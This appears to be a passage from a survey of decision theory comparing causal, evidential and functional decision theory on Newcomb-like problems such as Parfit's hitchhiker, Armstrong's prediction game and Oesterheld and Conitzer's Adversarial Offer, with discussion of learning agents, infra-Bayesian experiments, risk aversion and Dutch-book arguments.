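Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people already accept one-boxing in a problem with the same structure, Parfit's hitchhiker. An agent is dying in a desert and counts its death as a loss of $1,000,000. A driver offers to take it to the city if it will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She can't enforce the promise, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Once the agent is in the city, CDT and EDT both recommend keeping the money. The driver can usually foresee this, so she usually leaves followers of both theories in the desert, and they lose $990,000 on average. An agent whose procedure outputs "pay" loses 0.99 × $1,000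 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 on average, so FDT recommends paying.

In both problems, the Predictor provides a benefit worth $1 million if the agent would afterwards give up $1,000. Yet many people would pay the driver and also take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the difference comes from how the stories are told, since refusing to pay the driver also means betraying someone who saved your life. But if the agent cares about keeping its word, paying has some utility in itself, and CDT may recommend it too.

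They also argue from what CDT and EDT would recommend before the forecast. At that point, a follower of either theory would gladly bind itself to take only one of the transparent boxes. A follower of EDT would even pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing the contents. Followers of FDT need neither precaution, because they choose as they would have bound themselves to choose. A causal theorist can accept all this and reply that a good reason to bind oneself is not a reason to act as if one had done so.

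The same reasoning can be expensive when a Predictor makes a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer whose computer program will publish a secret, costing her victim $1,000,000. Once the program is running, only a payment of $1,000 can stop it, and she runs it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Suppose she has a 0.09% chance of wrongly predicting that someone who would refuse will pay. Refusing then costs $900 on average as a policy, while paying costs $1,000. FDT therefore recommends refusing, even to a victim who has received the demand, knows that the blackmailer was wrong, and will lose $1,000,000 by refusing. If the chance of error were above 0.1%, FDT would recommend paying.

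In *ACDT*, Armstrong's player chooses without seeing the forecast. Leaving therefore doesn't involve ignoring anything the player has learned, so someone who finds FDT's advice about the blackmailer absurd can still accept its calculation for Armstrong's game. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* links the strange cases to Predictors who forecast what an agent would do in circumstances that may never arise. It argues that these problems turn into game theory, which would explain why EDT and the logical decision theories can look irrational when those unlikely circumstances arise.

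### Timeless, updateless and functional decision theory

According to *Cheating Death in Damascus*, FDT generalises updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, and succeeds timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky published in 2010. In all three, the agent evaluates outputs of a decision procedure, but the theories differ in what the agent sets and how it uses its observations.

| Theory | What the agent sets | Whether it first updates on what it sees |
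|---|---|---|
| Timeless | The output of the computation it is now running | Yes |
| Updateless | A whole policy, with an act for every possible observation | No |
| Functional | The output for the observation it has made | No, the observation only selects which output to set |

The last row describes FDT's published formula. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which the agent chooses a whole policy, as in updateless decision theory. As far as they can tell, this makes a difference only in some problems with several agents.

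The counterfactual mugging problem shows why updating matters. An honest Predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. The coin has landed tails, and the Predictor explains the arrangement and asks for the money.

The hitchhiker who pays has been rescued, whereas this agent gets nothing for its $100. CDT and EDT recommend refusing. So does timeless decision theory, because an agent that has updated on tails gives no weight to what would have happened after heads. An updateless agent compares policies by their expected value before the toss. With a perfect Predictor, paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 and refusing is worth nothing, so the agent pays. It would also pay if the Predictor were less than perfect, as long as its accuracy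 was above 50.5%. FDT's formula also recommends paying, since the agent chooses its output for tails without discarding the possibility of heads.

Transparent boxes are harder for an agent that updates on what it sees before choosing. If it is certain that box B is full and then sets its output to "take both", the graph implies that the box was probably empty. The theory needs another rule to decide whether to keep the observation or the implied forecast.

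Neither complication affects Armstrong's game or the Adversarial Offer. The agent learns nothing about the forecast before choosing, so it doesn't matter whether the agent updates. All three theories recommend leaving, provided the Predictor has modelled the agent's procedure accurately enough.

### The verdicts compared

The table assumes a Predictor who models the agent's procedure. In Armstrong's game, she is 95% accurate and there is only one round. The CDT column gives orthodox CDT's advice, except for Death in Damascus, where that advice depends on what the man initially expects to do.

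| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both | Take one | Take one | The act doesn't cause the forecast, but it is evidence of it, and the forecast depends on the procedure. |
| Transparent Newcomb, both boxes full | Take both | Take both | Take one | Only FDT takes into account that a different output would probably have left box B empty. |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | Only FDT takes into account that the driver would probably have left a refuser behind. |
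| XOR Blackmail | Refuse | Pay | Refuse | Paying is a sign that there are no termites, but it doesn't affect whether there are any. |
| Death in Damascus, with a travel cost | No stable choice | Stay | Stay | Death will be in whichever city the man chooses, so travelling only adds a cost. |
| Armstrong's game | Say a word | Leave | Leave | A word is worth at least 1 if the forecast is held fixed, and −0.8 if it varies with the choice. |
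| Adversarial Offer | Buy a box | Refuse | Refuse | A box seems worth buying if the prediction is held fixed, but loses 25 cents on average. |

FDT agrees with EDT in Newcomb's problem, Death in Damascus, Armstrong's game and the Adversarial Offer. The two theories also arrive at the same numbers, because learning that one has said "zero" and supposing that one's procedure had output "zero" both give the forecast "zero" a probability of q. But EDT uses this probability because the word is evidence about the forecast, while FDT uses it because the forecast depends on the procedure. If the Predictor relied on the childhood record instead, and the word were still good evidence of its contents, EDT would still recommend leaving and FDT would not.

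CDT's assumption can be costly when Death in Damascus includes a travel cost. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the man values survival at $1,000,000 and the journey to Aleppo at −$1,000. Joyce's procedure leaves him with a credence of 50.05% that he will stay in Damascus, because at that point the extra chance of meeting Death there balances the cost of the journey. If he then acts at random with these probabilities, and Death can foresee the result, he dies either way and wastes the $1,000 almost half the time.

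*Cheating Death in Damascus* (*Journal of Philosophy*, 2020) adds Mount Olympus as a third destination. Dying in Damascus or Aleppo is worth 0, and surviving in either is worth 1,000. Dying on Olympus is worth 500, because the man can then talk to the gods, but surviving there is worth −1 because of the climb. If Death is on Olympus, both cities are worth 1,000 and Olympus is worth 500. If Death is in one of the cities, that city is worth 0, the other 1,000, and Olympus −1.

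Each city is therefore better than Olympus wherever Death is waiting, and every standard version of CDT rules out the climb. But if Death can foresee the man's choice, going to either city brings 0 and climbing brings 500, so EDT and FDT both recommend climbing Olympus. Levinstein and Soares think only FDT does so for the right reason, since EDT would treat an accidental correlation the same way.

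In XOR Blackmail, followers of FDT and CDT both refuse to pay, but again for different reasons. A follower of CDT believes that if she had paid, the letter would still have come and she would still have termites. In that case, the Predictor, who is never wrong, would have been wrong. A follower of FDT believes that if her decision procedure had output "pay", she would still have termites but the letter would not have come.

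Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in every "fair" problem they have been able to construct, meaning one whose result depends only on what the agent does in it. They admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely. A game might, for example, punish anyone who acts the same way as a copy of a particular FDT agent. Such a game fits the rough definition because its result depends only on behaviour, yet that agent always loses and followers of other theories may win.

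### FDT in a simulated population

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, used a computer program to test whether FDT agents would spread through a population when competing with CDT agents. In each generation, the agents played many rounds of a game. The program then copied 1% of them, with high earners more likely to be chosen, and removed 1%, with low earners more likely to be chosen. It also gave 0.1% of the population a new type at random.

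The first game was a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation paid 7 each and mutual defection paid 4 each, while a lone defector got 10 and a lone cooperator got 1. The population of 10,000 began with equal numbers of FDT agents, unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors, who stood in for CDT. Before choosing, each agent received a 90% accurate signal of its opponent's type. The FDT agents cooperated if the signal indicated another FDT agent and defected otherwise. In the first generation, their expected payoff was 6.8 per round, compared with 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for cooperators.

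FDT agents came to dominate the population. When Topper lowered the signal's accuracy to 60% or less, FDT agents always defected and did no better than CDT agents, but an accuracy of about 65% was enough for them to take over eventually. They also took over in six runs with random payoffs and in a run that began with a large majority of CDT agents. The last result depended on mutation. Without it, the CDT majority stayed at about nine to one.

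In the transparent Newcomb problem, the prizes were 10,000 and 1,000 and the Predictor was 99% accurate. An FDT agent could expect 9,910 per round and a CDT agent 1,100, and FDT agents soon dominated. With random prizes and an accuracy anywhere between 50% and 100%, FDT agents quickly dominated in three of six runs. The lowest accuracy in those three runs was 68.9%.

In the last game, players chose a number between 0 and 100, trying to guess two thirds of the average guess. Some agents guessed at random. The FDT agents assumed that other FDT agents would make the same guess as they did, while the CDT agents left other CDT agents out of their estimate. With equal numbers of each type, the CDT agents guessed 23.68 and the FDT agents guessed 21.05, which was exactly right. The population settled at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT. Topper acknowledges that this was a rather shallow model of CDT, and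 a causal theorist would object that CDT allows an agent to predict other CDT agents' guesses.

A causal theorist would also expect the results for the other two games. An agent's type caused both its behaviour and the signal that others received, so a breeder who followed CDT would also have chosen to breed FDT agents. Sjölander's policy-maker has the same kind of reason to teach people to leave Armstrong's game. The simulation supports the claim that FDT's dispositions benefit an agent when others can detect them, but not the claim that a forecast depends non-causally on the choice.

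Topper did not include EDT agents, and none of the three games allowed players to leave. If Armstrong's game were added with a 95% accurate Predictor, agents that left would earn 0 and CDT agents would lose 0.8 in a single round. Agents that left would therefore spread, whether they followed FDT or EDT or had inherited a habit of leaving.

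## Leaving through learning or through caution

An agent may also learn to leave by losing. Suppose a player in Armstrong's game tracks the average payoff from saying each word and always chooses the option with the highest average, counting leaving as 0. Each word's average starts with an assumed payoff of 1, which counts as one observation. If the player says "zero" and loses 1, the average for "zero" falls to (1 − 1)/2 = 0. It then says "one" and loses 1 again, so that average also falls to 0. If the player breaks ties in favour of playing, it tries each word once more, and both averages fall to (1 − 1 − 1)/3 = −1/3. Both words now rank below leaving, so the player leaves after four losses.

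The player leaves early enough to avoid most of the losses. If the Predictor is 95% accurate, the player loses about 3 units on average, compared with 16 for a player that never leaves. If the Predictor only guesses, an unlucky run makes the player leave a favourable game one time in sixteen, which lowers its average gain from 2 to 1.875.

The player has estimated the average payoff of a round in which it says a given word, which is the onlooker's figure of 3 − 4q. It has no credence about the forecast and doesn't need to know that there is a Predictor. It would learn the same thing from a slot machine that paid out equally rarely.

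But the player has no results to estimate from in the first round, so it relies on its starting assumption. If that had been below 0, it would never have played. A buyer who receives the Adversarial Offer only once would have to learn from other people's results, which can mislead. If the son in Nozick's example could try both careers many times, he would have the same genes each time, so his own record would favour the academic career, which he enjoys more. But other people's records would show scholars dying young more often, because more of them have the gene.

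Learning from one's own rewards also leads to one-boxing in some versions of Newcomb's problem. Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, used standard reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to prefer. Their programs learned the expected-utility solution, which in Newcomb's problem is to take one box.

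### Learning where the arrows go

Armstrong's ACDT agent reasons about causes. It deletes the arrows that lead into its decision, as CDT does, but it may then add arrows from its decision to any other node in its graph, including the forecast. It learns from experience which graph predicts best.

Suppose the agent considers two graphs for Armstrong's game and treats each round as a separate bet. On the first graph, no arrow leads from its word to the forecast, and the two are equally likely to match or differ, so a word is worth 1. On the second, there is such an arrow and they match 95% of the time, so a word is worth −0.8. A loss is 1.9 times as likely on the second graph as on the first. The agent leaves once its credence in the arrow passes 1/1.8, or about 0.56. This takes one loss if its credence starts at 0.5 and eight if it starts at 0.01.

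The agent could leave sooner by learning from other players, but Armstrong points out that it must first learn that similar agents' results are evidence about its own situation. He also suggests giving it a higher initial credence in the arrow whenever it has the kind of evidence that would convince us a Predictor is accurate.

Once the agent has added the arrow, it calculates as if the forecast would have been different had it said the other word. In that sense, its model already contains non-causal dependence. But its only evidence is that the word and the forecast match, and a graph on which the player's habits produce both would predict the same matches. The agent can't use the habits in its calculation because it has deleted the arrow from them to its decision. The new arrow restores the correlation that this deletion removed.

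A coin flip that the Predictor can't foresee would help distinguish the two explanations. If the player used it to choose words and the match rate fell to one half, the earlier matches must have come from something the coin bypassed, such as the player's habits or its reasoning. If the forecasts still matched, habits could not explain them. ACDT doesn't require such a test, so a learned arrow is weak evidence that the forecast depends on the choice.

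### When the Predictor knows only a tendency

The learners described so far face a Predictor who forecasts the particular word they say. Some Predictors may know only how likely an agent is to choose each option. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies such problems, in which the reward depends on both the agent's action and its policy (its probability of taking each action). In one of the paper's examples, other drivers who know that self-driving cars are timid will cut in front of one, even on a day when it happens to drive aggressively.

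Bell and colleagues considered learners that estimate the value of each action, usually take the one with the highest estimate, and sometimes try the others. They proved that if such a learner settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action the learner still takes is best for an agent with that policy.

In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 with a probability equal to the learner's probability of one-boxing, and taking both boxes always adds 5. An agent that always one-boxes gets 10, and one that always two-boxes gets 5. But a learner that usually one-boxes gets about 15 when it tries taking both, so it can settle only on two-boxing, which earns half as much as always one-boxing. They note that this difficulty disappears if the Predictor forecasts the action itself with a fixed accuracy,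 because the learner then faces an ordinary learning problem. This explains why other learners take one box.

None of their examples allows the agent to leave, but their theorem has a consequence for the Adversarial Offer. Suppose the seller always knows the buyer's current tendency but can't foresee its experiments. A buyer that almost always refuses will then find $3 in any box it buys as an experiment. This gain of $2 raises its average for that box above 0, so it begins to buy the box regularly. The seller foresees these purchases, so the buyer loses $1 each time, and after about two purchases the average falls below 0 again. If the buyer experiments less and less often, these episodes become rare and it ends up refusing nearly every offer, though it never stops buying permanently.

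A learner that chooses at random but favours options that have done better might instead settle on buying each box half the time. It would then gain 50 cents per offer, because the seller knows only the probabilities. Bell and colleagues found this kind of behaviour in a version of Death in Damascus where dying in Aleppo is worth 5 and dying in Damascus is worth 0. When they reduced the randomness slowly enough, their learner reliably ended up going to Aleppo two thirds of the time, which is the best policy.

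Learning doesn't always settle. In a game of rock-paper-scissors where a win was worth 1 and a loss −10, the opponent chose each move with the same probability as the learner. In experiments, the learners swung from one favourite move to another, and in one set of runs each swing lasted longer than the one before. Bell and colleagues suspect that these learners can never settle in this game, but have not proved it.

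### A learner that comes to accept a sure payoff

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes learners that will leave a losing game in the long run. It starts from a problem in which no agent can know what both options are worth and also choose the better one. One option pays 1/2 for certain. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the sure option in this very problem, and 0 otherwise. If the agent knows it will take the sure option, it knows the other is worth 1 and should switch. If it knows it will take the other option, it knows that option is worth 0 and should switch back.

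Their learner instead faces a long series of decisions and considers many hypotheses about how to choose. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The learner must meet two conditions:

- In the long run, it must not expect more on average than it receives.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the learner itself expects, the learner may go on rejecting it only if it has tested the recommendation again and again, and the rewards have fallen further and further short of what was promised.

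Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such a learner, which holds an auction before every decision. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its funds. The winner determines the choice, pays its bid and collects the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of funds, but they receive a small regular allowance, so the learner eventually tests them again.

In the problem above, one hypothesis is "take the sure option and expect 1/2". Its promise is always correct, so the learner can reject it only a finite number of times. After that, the learner always expects at least 1/2, and by the first condition it must also receive 1/2 on average, which it can do only by taking the sure option almost every time. More generally, if one option guarantees some amount and the learner can easily identify that option, the learner's long-run average will be at least that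 amount.

Leaving Armstrong's game guarantees 0. Over a long series of such games, a learner of this kind can't keep losing on average. If the Predictor stays 95% accurate about the learner, the learner must eventually leave almost every time. If the Predictor only guesses, each word is a lottery worth 1 on average, and by a related theorem the learner will eventually earn at least that much.

This theory never assigns a reward to an option that the learner didn't take. The learner therefore leaves without any view about what the Predictor would have forecast if the learner had chosen differently. Many theories of repeated choice do use such rewards, to evaluate a learner by its regret, meaning how much more it would have earned by choosing differently. By that standard, a learner that takes the sure 1/2 does badly, because the other option would have paid 1 each time. Oesterheld and colleagues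 reject the standard, partly because an agent may have to earn less to reduce its regret.

The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so it doesn't limit how much the learner loses before it starts leaving. The learner may also keep testing other hypotheses forever, though less and less often. Nor does the guarantee protect against XOR Blackmail. Oesterheld and colleagues say that their learners generally choose as EDT recommends, and a homeowner who learned this way from a long series of termite letters would learn to pay. Paying always loses her exactly $1,000, so its result is guaranteed. To learn to refuse, she would have to compare whole policies, including their results in periods when no letter comes.

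### Preparing for the least favourable forecast

A buyer that faces the Adversarial Offer only once needs a reason other than experience to refuse it. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a cautious version of CDT that provides one. The buyer may have no good basis for a single credence about the seller's prediction, so it considers several. Under the maximin rule, it calculates each option's expected value using the credence that is worst for that option, then chooses the option with the highest value.

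Suppose the buyer considers two credences about the seller's prediction. The first assigns probability 0.75 to box 1 and 0.25 to box 2, and the second reverses these figures.

| Option | Seller probably predicted box 1 | Seller probably predicted box 2 | Worst value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −$0.25 | $1.25 | −$0.25 |
| Buy box 2 | $1.25 | −$0.25 | −$0.25 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The buyer therefore refuses. The same rule recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If the agent's credence that the million is in the opaque box ranges from 1% to 99%, the minimum expected value is $10,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. Two-boxing is $1,000 better at every credence, so it has the higher minimum whatever the range.

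Maximin also solves Borchert and Spencer's combined problem, which no average of CDT and EDT solves. If the agent's credences include certainty of each possible forecast, the worst-case value is $0 for either box, $20 for paying for the envelope, and $40 for taking it for free. Maximin therefore lets an agent avoid the boxes without paying unnecessarily.

The range of credences is difficult to choose. In Armstrong's game with a 95% accurate Predictor, one could use the credences that the player would have after each choice. The player would be 95% confident that the forecast was "zero" after saying "zero", and only 5% confident of that after saying "one". The worst credence for each word is the one the player would have after saying it, so each word is worth −0.8 and the player leaves. In Newcomb's problem, the worst credence is the same for both choices, because the player does worse if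 the box is empty whichever choice they make. The rule therefore agrees with EDT in Armstrong's game and with CDT in Newcomb's problem.

A player that sets its range in this way uses the correlation between its choice and the forecast, without having to think the forecast depends on the choice. But maximin does not require this range. If the player's credence that the forecast is "zero" ranged only from 0.3 to 0.7, each word would be worth at least 0.2, and it would play. If the range ran from 0 to 1, the player would leave even when the Predictor was guessing, and miss a game worth 2.

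An orthodox causal theorist may object that the two boxes are nearly complementary bets, since at least one of them is always full. Some philosophers hold that a rational agent should always accept one bet in such a pair at a suitable price, and anyone with a single credence will do so. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite Seamus Bradley, who argues that an agent with several credences need not.

A cautious player who would otherwise leave Armstrong's game may play if it can use a coin to choose a word. If the Predictor can't foresee how the coin lands, tossing it is worth 1 whatever the forecast. Under orthodox CDT, the player is at best indifferent to the coin, but under maximin it strictly prefers the coin both to choosing a word directly and to leaving. If the Predictor can foresee the result, the player can include this in its credences, since it controls neither the forecast nor how the coin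 lands. Tossing the coin is then worth −0.8, and the player leaves.

### Experiments with infra-Bayesian agents

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and others introduced in 2020, combines this kind of caution with learning. An infra-Bayesian agent averages over possibilities when it can assign them probabilities. When it can't, which is called Knightian uncertainty, it considers the worst case. When an observation rules out some possible histories, the agent keeps track of the value they would have had, so that its later choices stay consistent with its original plan.

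Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small working version. Most of their tests used a bandit, a choice between two arms that give rewards with different probabilities. When they gave the agent only ordinary probabilities, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four bandit environments.

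In another test, the agent knew only that the first arm paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism could change these probabilities at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guaranteed an average payout of at least 0.4. Its worst result was better than the Bayesian agents' worst, but the comparison was weak because Aryal and colleagues had made each Bayesian agent certain of one extreme case. They acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

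The most informative test of caution involved a trap. One arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agents had to learn which was which. In risky worlds, the 0.7 arm could also cause a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had Knightian uncertainty about whether the world was risky, while the Bayesian agents started with a credence. The table gives the results for agents that always chose the option they currently ranked highest. Regret is the shortfall from the best policy for the actual world.

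| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Initial credence that the world is risky | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

Caution prevented large losses when the Bayesian agent's initial credence was badly wrong, but gained nothing when that credence was right. In mostly safe worlds, the cautious agent's median regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian agent's. Similarly, a player that leaves the game out of caution can expect to be protected if it has underestimated the Predictor, but to give up good games if it hasn't.

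Aryal and colleagues also tried Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the transparent box and a possible $10 in the opaque one. If the predictor's accuracy is q, one-boxing earns 10q dollars on average and two-boxing earns 10(1 − q) + 1, so one-boxing is better when q is above 0.55. The agent took one box above this accuracy and both boxes below it.

Caution doesn't explain this result, since the maximin version of CDT takes both boxes. Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs, the accuracy and a model in which the forecast varies with the agent's policy, so it had nothing to learn. They say that it one-boxes for the right reason, unlike a follower of EDT, but they built that reason into its model. If they gave the same agent a similar model of Armstrong's game, it wouldn't leave, because the Predictor in their model knows only the probabilities in the agent's policy, so the agent could say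 each word half the time and expect to gain 1.

### Aversion to risk

A causal theorist who prefers a single credence can be cautious about outcomes instead. Solomon does this with a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak. To value an option, the agent starts with the utility of its worst outcome and adds each possible improvement in utility, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², uncertain improvements count for less, so the agent is risk-averse.

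In the Frustrater case, suppose the agent has a credence of 0.5 that the Predictor forecast the envelope, and 0.25 for each box. Each box has a 0.75 chance of holding at least $50 and a 0.25 chance of holding $100. Each box's ordinary expected value is $50, but with r(p) = p² it is worth (0.75² + 0.25²) × $50 = $31.25. The envelope is still worth $40, so the agent takes it.

If the agent is sure enough that the Predictor predicted it would take the envelope, it expects to find $50 in each box and takes one of the boxes. An agent that revises its credences as it deliberates ends up indifferent between the three options. Solomon calculates that, with a 90% accurate Predictor, this agent would then be about 85% confident that it will take the envelope.

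Risk aversion is less effective in Armstrong's game. Let m be the player's credence that a word differs from the forecast. With r(p) = p², that word is worth −1 + 4m². At least one word always has an m of at least 1/2, so the better word is never worth less than 0, and the player never prefers leaving to playing, though it can be indifferent. If a run of losses with "one" convinces the player that the next forecast is 90% likely to be "one", then "zero" is worth −1 + 4 × 0.81 = 2.24, and it plays. A more risk-averse player would leave when the forecasts seemed equally likely, but would return once it was confident enough about the next forecast.

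The same happens in the Adversarial Offer. A buyer with r(p) = p² who thinks each box has an even chance of being full values buying one at −$0.25 and refuses. But once the buyer is sure it will refuse, it gives each box a 0.875 chance of being full, as a follower of orthodox CDT would. A box is then worth about $1.30 more to it than the price, so refusing is still not ratifiable.

These calculations don't use the Predictor's accuracy, so a risk-averse player treats Armstrong's game like any other gamble with the same apparent odds. Such a player would also refuse to bet on a fair coin that wins 2.9 or loses 1. With r(p) = p², this bet is worth −0.025, although it gains 0.95 on average and involves no predictor. These amounts are utilities, so the player can't justify refusing on the grounds that extra money matters less to the rich.

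Solomon thinks the similarity to ordinary gambles supports his explanation. In an example by the economist Maurice Allais, many people likewise prefer 1 for certain to a lottery ticket with an 89% chance of 1, a 10% chance of 2 and a 1% chance of nothing. The ticket has an expected utility of 1.09, but with r(p) = p² it is worth only 0.9901. If this preference is rational, a causal theorist can adopt Buchak's theory and take the envelope for the same reason. If it isn't, Solomon thinks the causal theorist can dismiss the appeal of the envelope as the same mistake.

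He also shows that the explanation fails in a version of Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* with no fee for the coin. In that version, going to Aleppo, staying in Damascus and tossing the coin all have the same worst outcome and, once the man is undecided, the same apparent chance of survival. Aversion to risk therefore leaves him indifferent between the three and gives him no reason to toss the coin, however good Death's record of prediction is.

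## Paying in advance to avoid the game

An agent that would not leave a game may still pay to avoid being offered it. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's Adversarial Offer with Opt-Out, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday, and on Monday the buyer can pay 20 cents to cancel Tuesday's sale. The buyer knows these rules. The seller does not try to predict whether he will pay, and he cannot commit on Monday to a particular choice on Tuesday.

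A buyer who follows orthodox CDT pays the fee, because he expects that he would otherwise buy a box on Tuesday and lose more than the fee on average. He would pay any fee below 25 cents, although he could refuse both offers and lose nothing.

On Monday, he predicts Tuesday's purchase as an onlooker would. Suppose he thinks he is equally likely to buy either box and is certain that the seller has predicted he will buy one of them. His credences on Monday are then as follows.

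| Box he would buy | Box the seller predicted | Credence | Result if he doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.375 | −$1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.125 | +$2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.375 | −$1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.125 | +$2 |

The average result is a loss of 25 cents. On Tuesday, when he has to choose the box himself, his expected gain under CDT is 50 cents from either one. He has learned nothing overnight that would explain the 75-cent difference.

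The table shows only how likely each purchase is to go with each prediction. The buyer could fill in the same numbers if he thought the seller had simply noticed his habits. He does not have to believe that she would have predicted something else if he had been going to choose differently. Correlation is therefore enough to give him a reason to avoid the game, if he can do so in advance. But he has this reason only because he expects to buy a box when the time comes.

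An agent that followed EDT on Monday and expected to follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay. For the same reason, the seller hopes that the buyer won't pay on Monday. Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that the buyer can be exploited because he will buy a box on Tuesday, not because he uses CDT on Monday.

### Why this counts as a Dutch book

A Dutch book is a set of offers, each acceptable to an agent, that together guarantee it a loss. Oesterheld and Conitzer wanted a Dutch book because CDT and EDT disagree about how to calculate expectations, so a causal theorist can more easily dispute the significance of an expected loss than that of a certain loss, which is 20 cents in their example.

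Oesterheld and Conitzer put the extra choice before the sale, which avoids a problem with the simpler plan of letting the buyer return a box for a small fee. Suppose the fee is 10 cents. The buyer regrets the purchase as soon as he has made it, because he then thinks the box is worth only 75 cents, so he would return it to get 90 cents back. But a follower of CDT who foresees this expects to lose 10 cents by buying, so he may refuse both boxes and leave the game.

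Some philosophers require that the bookmaker in a Dutch book know no more than the customer, but the seller knows what she predicted. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that someone else could make the prediction, fill the boxes and give them to the seller. If she never looks inside, she knows no more about their contents than the buyer does.

A causal theorist could also deny that Dutch books show anything about rationality. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that Dutch books are among the most influential arguments for maximising expected utility, which CDT also requires. They think it would be odd to accept those arguments but ignore this one.

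### Whether choices must agree over time

Causal theorists already accept that an agent may view the same choice differently at different times. In Newcomb's problem, a follower of CDT would pay up to $979,000 to bind itself to one-boxing before a 99% accurate Predictor examines it, but would take both boxes afterwards if it hadn't bound itself. Most decision theorists don't count this against CDT, because the commitment can affect the prediction only if the agent makes it beforehand.

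Followers of EDT change their minds in a similar way once they see the money in transparent boxes.

Oesterheld and Conitzer accept both explanations but think neither helps the buyer. In the first case, the agent loses its influence over the forecast when the Predictor examines it. In the second, its choice stops being evidence about the money once it has seen the boxes. Nothing similar happens between Monday and Tuesday, because the seller has already made her prediction by Monday and the buyer learns nothing more about it before he chooses. They add that defenders of such changes of mind often argue that the changes don't permit a Dutch book.

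A causal theorist could reply that the buyer's control does change, because on Tuesday he can control which box he buys. Schwarz develops this reply in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, where he discusses Ahmed's Newcomb Insurance problem. In it, the transparent box is empty and the opaque one holds $100 only if the Predictor forecast one-boxing. After choosing, the agent must bet on whether the forecast was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

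| Plan | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet that the forecast was right | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one box, bet that it was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Take both boxes, bet that it was right | $25 | $25 |
| Take both boxes, bet that it was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

An agent that trusts the Predictor will bet that the forecast was right. Under the version of CDT that Schwarz prefers, the agent should take one box first, for an expected total of almost $125. But taking both boxes and betting that the forecast was wrong would pay $50 more under either forecast. Ahmed thinks this undermines the dominance argument for two-boxing. He thinks that if agents should never choose an act when they know another act would leave them better off, the same should apply to sequences of acts.

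Schwarz replies that an agent controls only its present act, so the agent in Newcomb Insurance can't choose both stages at once. Schwarz also rejects the principle that if a plan has the highest expected utility, each step must also have the highest expected utility once the agent has taken the earlier steps. He points out that in some cases a plan can have the highest expected utility only if the agent believes it won't choose that plan.

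This is a good defence in Newcomb Insurance, where the inconsistency costs the agent nothing. If the Predictor is right, the agent gains $125, while an agent following the supposedly better plan would lose $25. It is less convincing in the Opt-Out, because someone who refuses both offers always ends up 20 cents richer than someone who pays.

Ahmed (2018), in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, rejects the idea that agents have a special perspective on their own acts. He thinks CDT leads to guaranteed losses because an agent who takes this perspective ignores evidential connections that any observer can see. This fits the buyer, who views Tuesday's purchase as an observer on Monday and as an agent on Tuesday.

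But EDT may face a similar problem. According to *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024), the arguments that CDT and EDT are inconsistent over time rely on certain assumptions about what agents know. Under those assumptions, much the same argument applies to every theory that satisfies two attractive postulates. Inconsistency over time would then be a weak reason to prefer one theory to another, and the case against CDT would depend on the money the buyer loses.

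### Whether a rational buyer would expect to buy

A causal theorist can also deny that a rational buyer would expect to lose money on Tuesday. Schwarz thinks the buyer should remain undecided between the boxes, and concludes that the buyer shouldn't pay on Monday if the seller can't foresee how this indecision will end.

If the seller can foresee how the indecision ends, the buyer has no stable option under Schwarz's theory. Schwarz considers two possibilities. Refusing the boxes may still be better than buying one, in which case the buyer has no reason to pay on Monday. Or there may be no rational guidance about what to do, in which case he may pay if he expects to buy a box anyway. Schwarz argues that in either case, CDT does not recommend both the payment and the purchase that makes the payment worthwhile.

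On Schwarz's view, a buyer who pays is protecting himself from a choice that his theory doesn't endorse. This may save CDT from the charge of recommending a sure loss. But if rationality doesn't favor any choice on Tuesday, the buyer still has no reason to refuse the boxes then, even though refusing is free.
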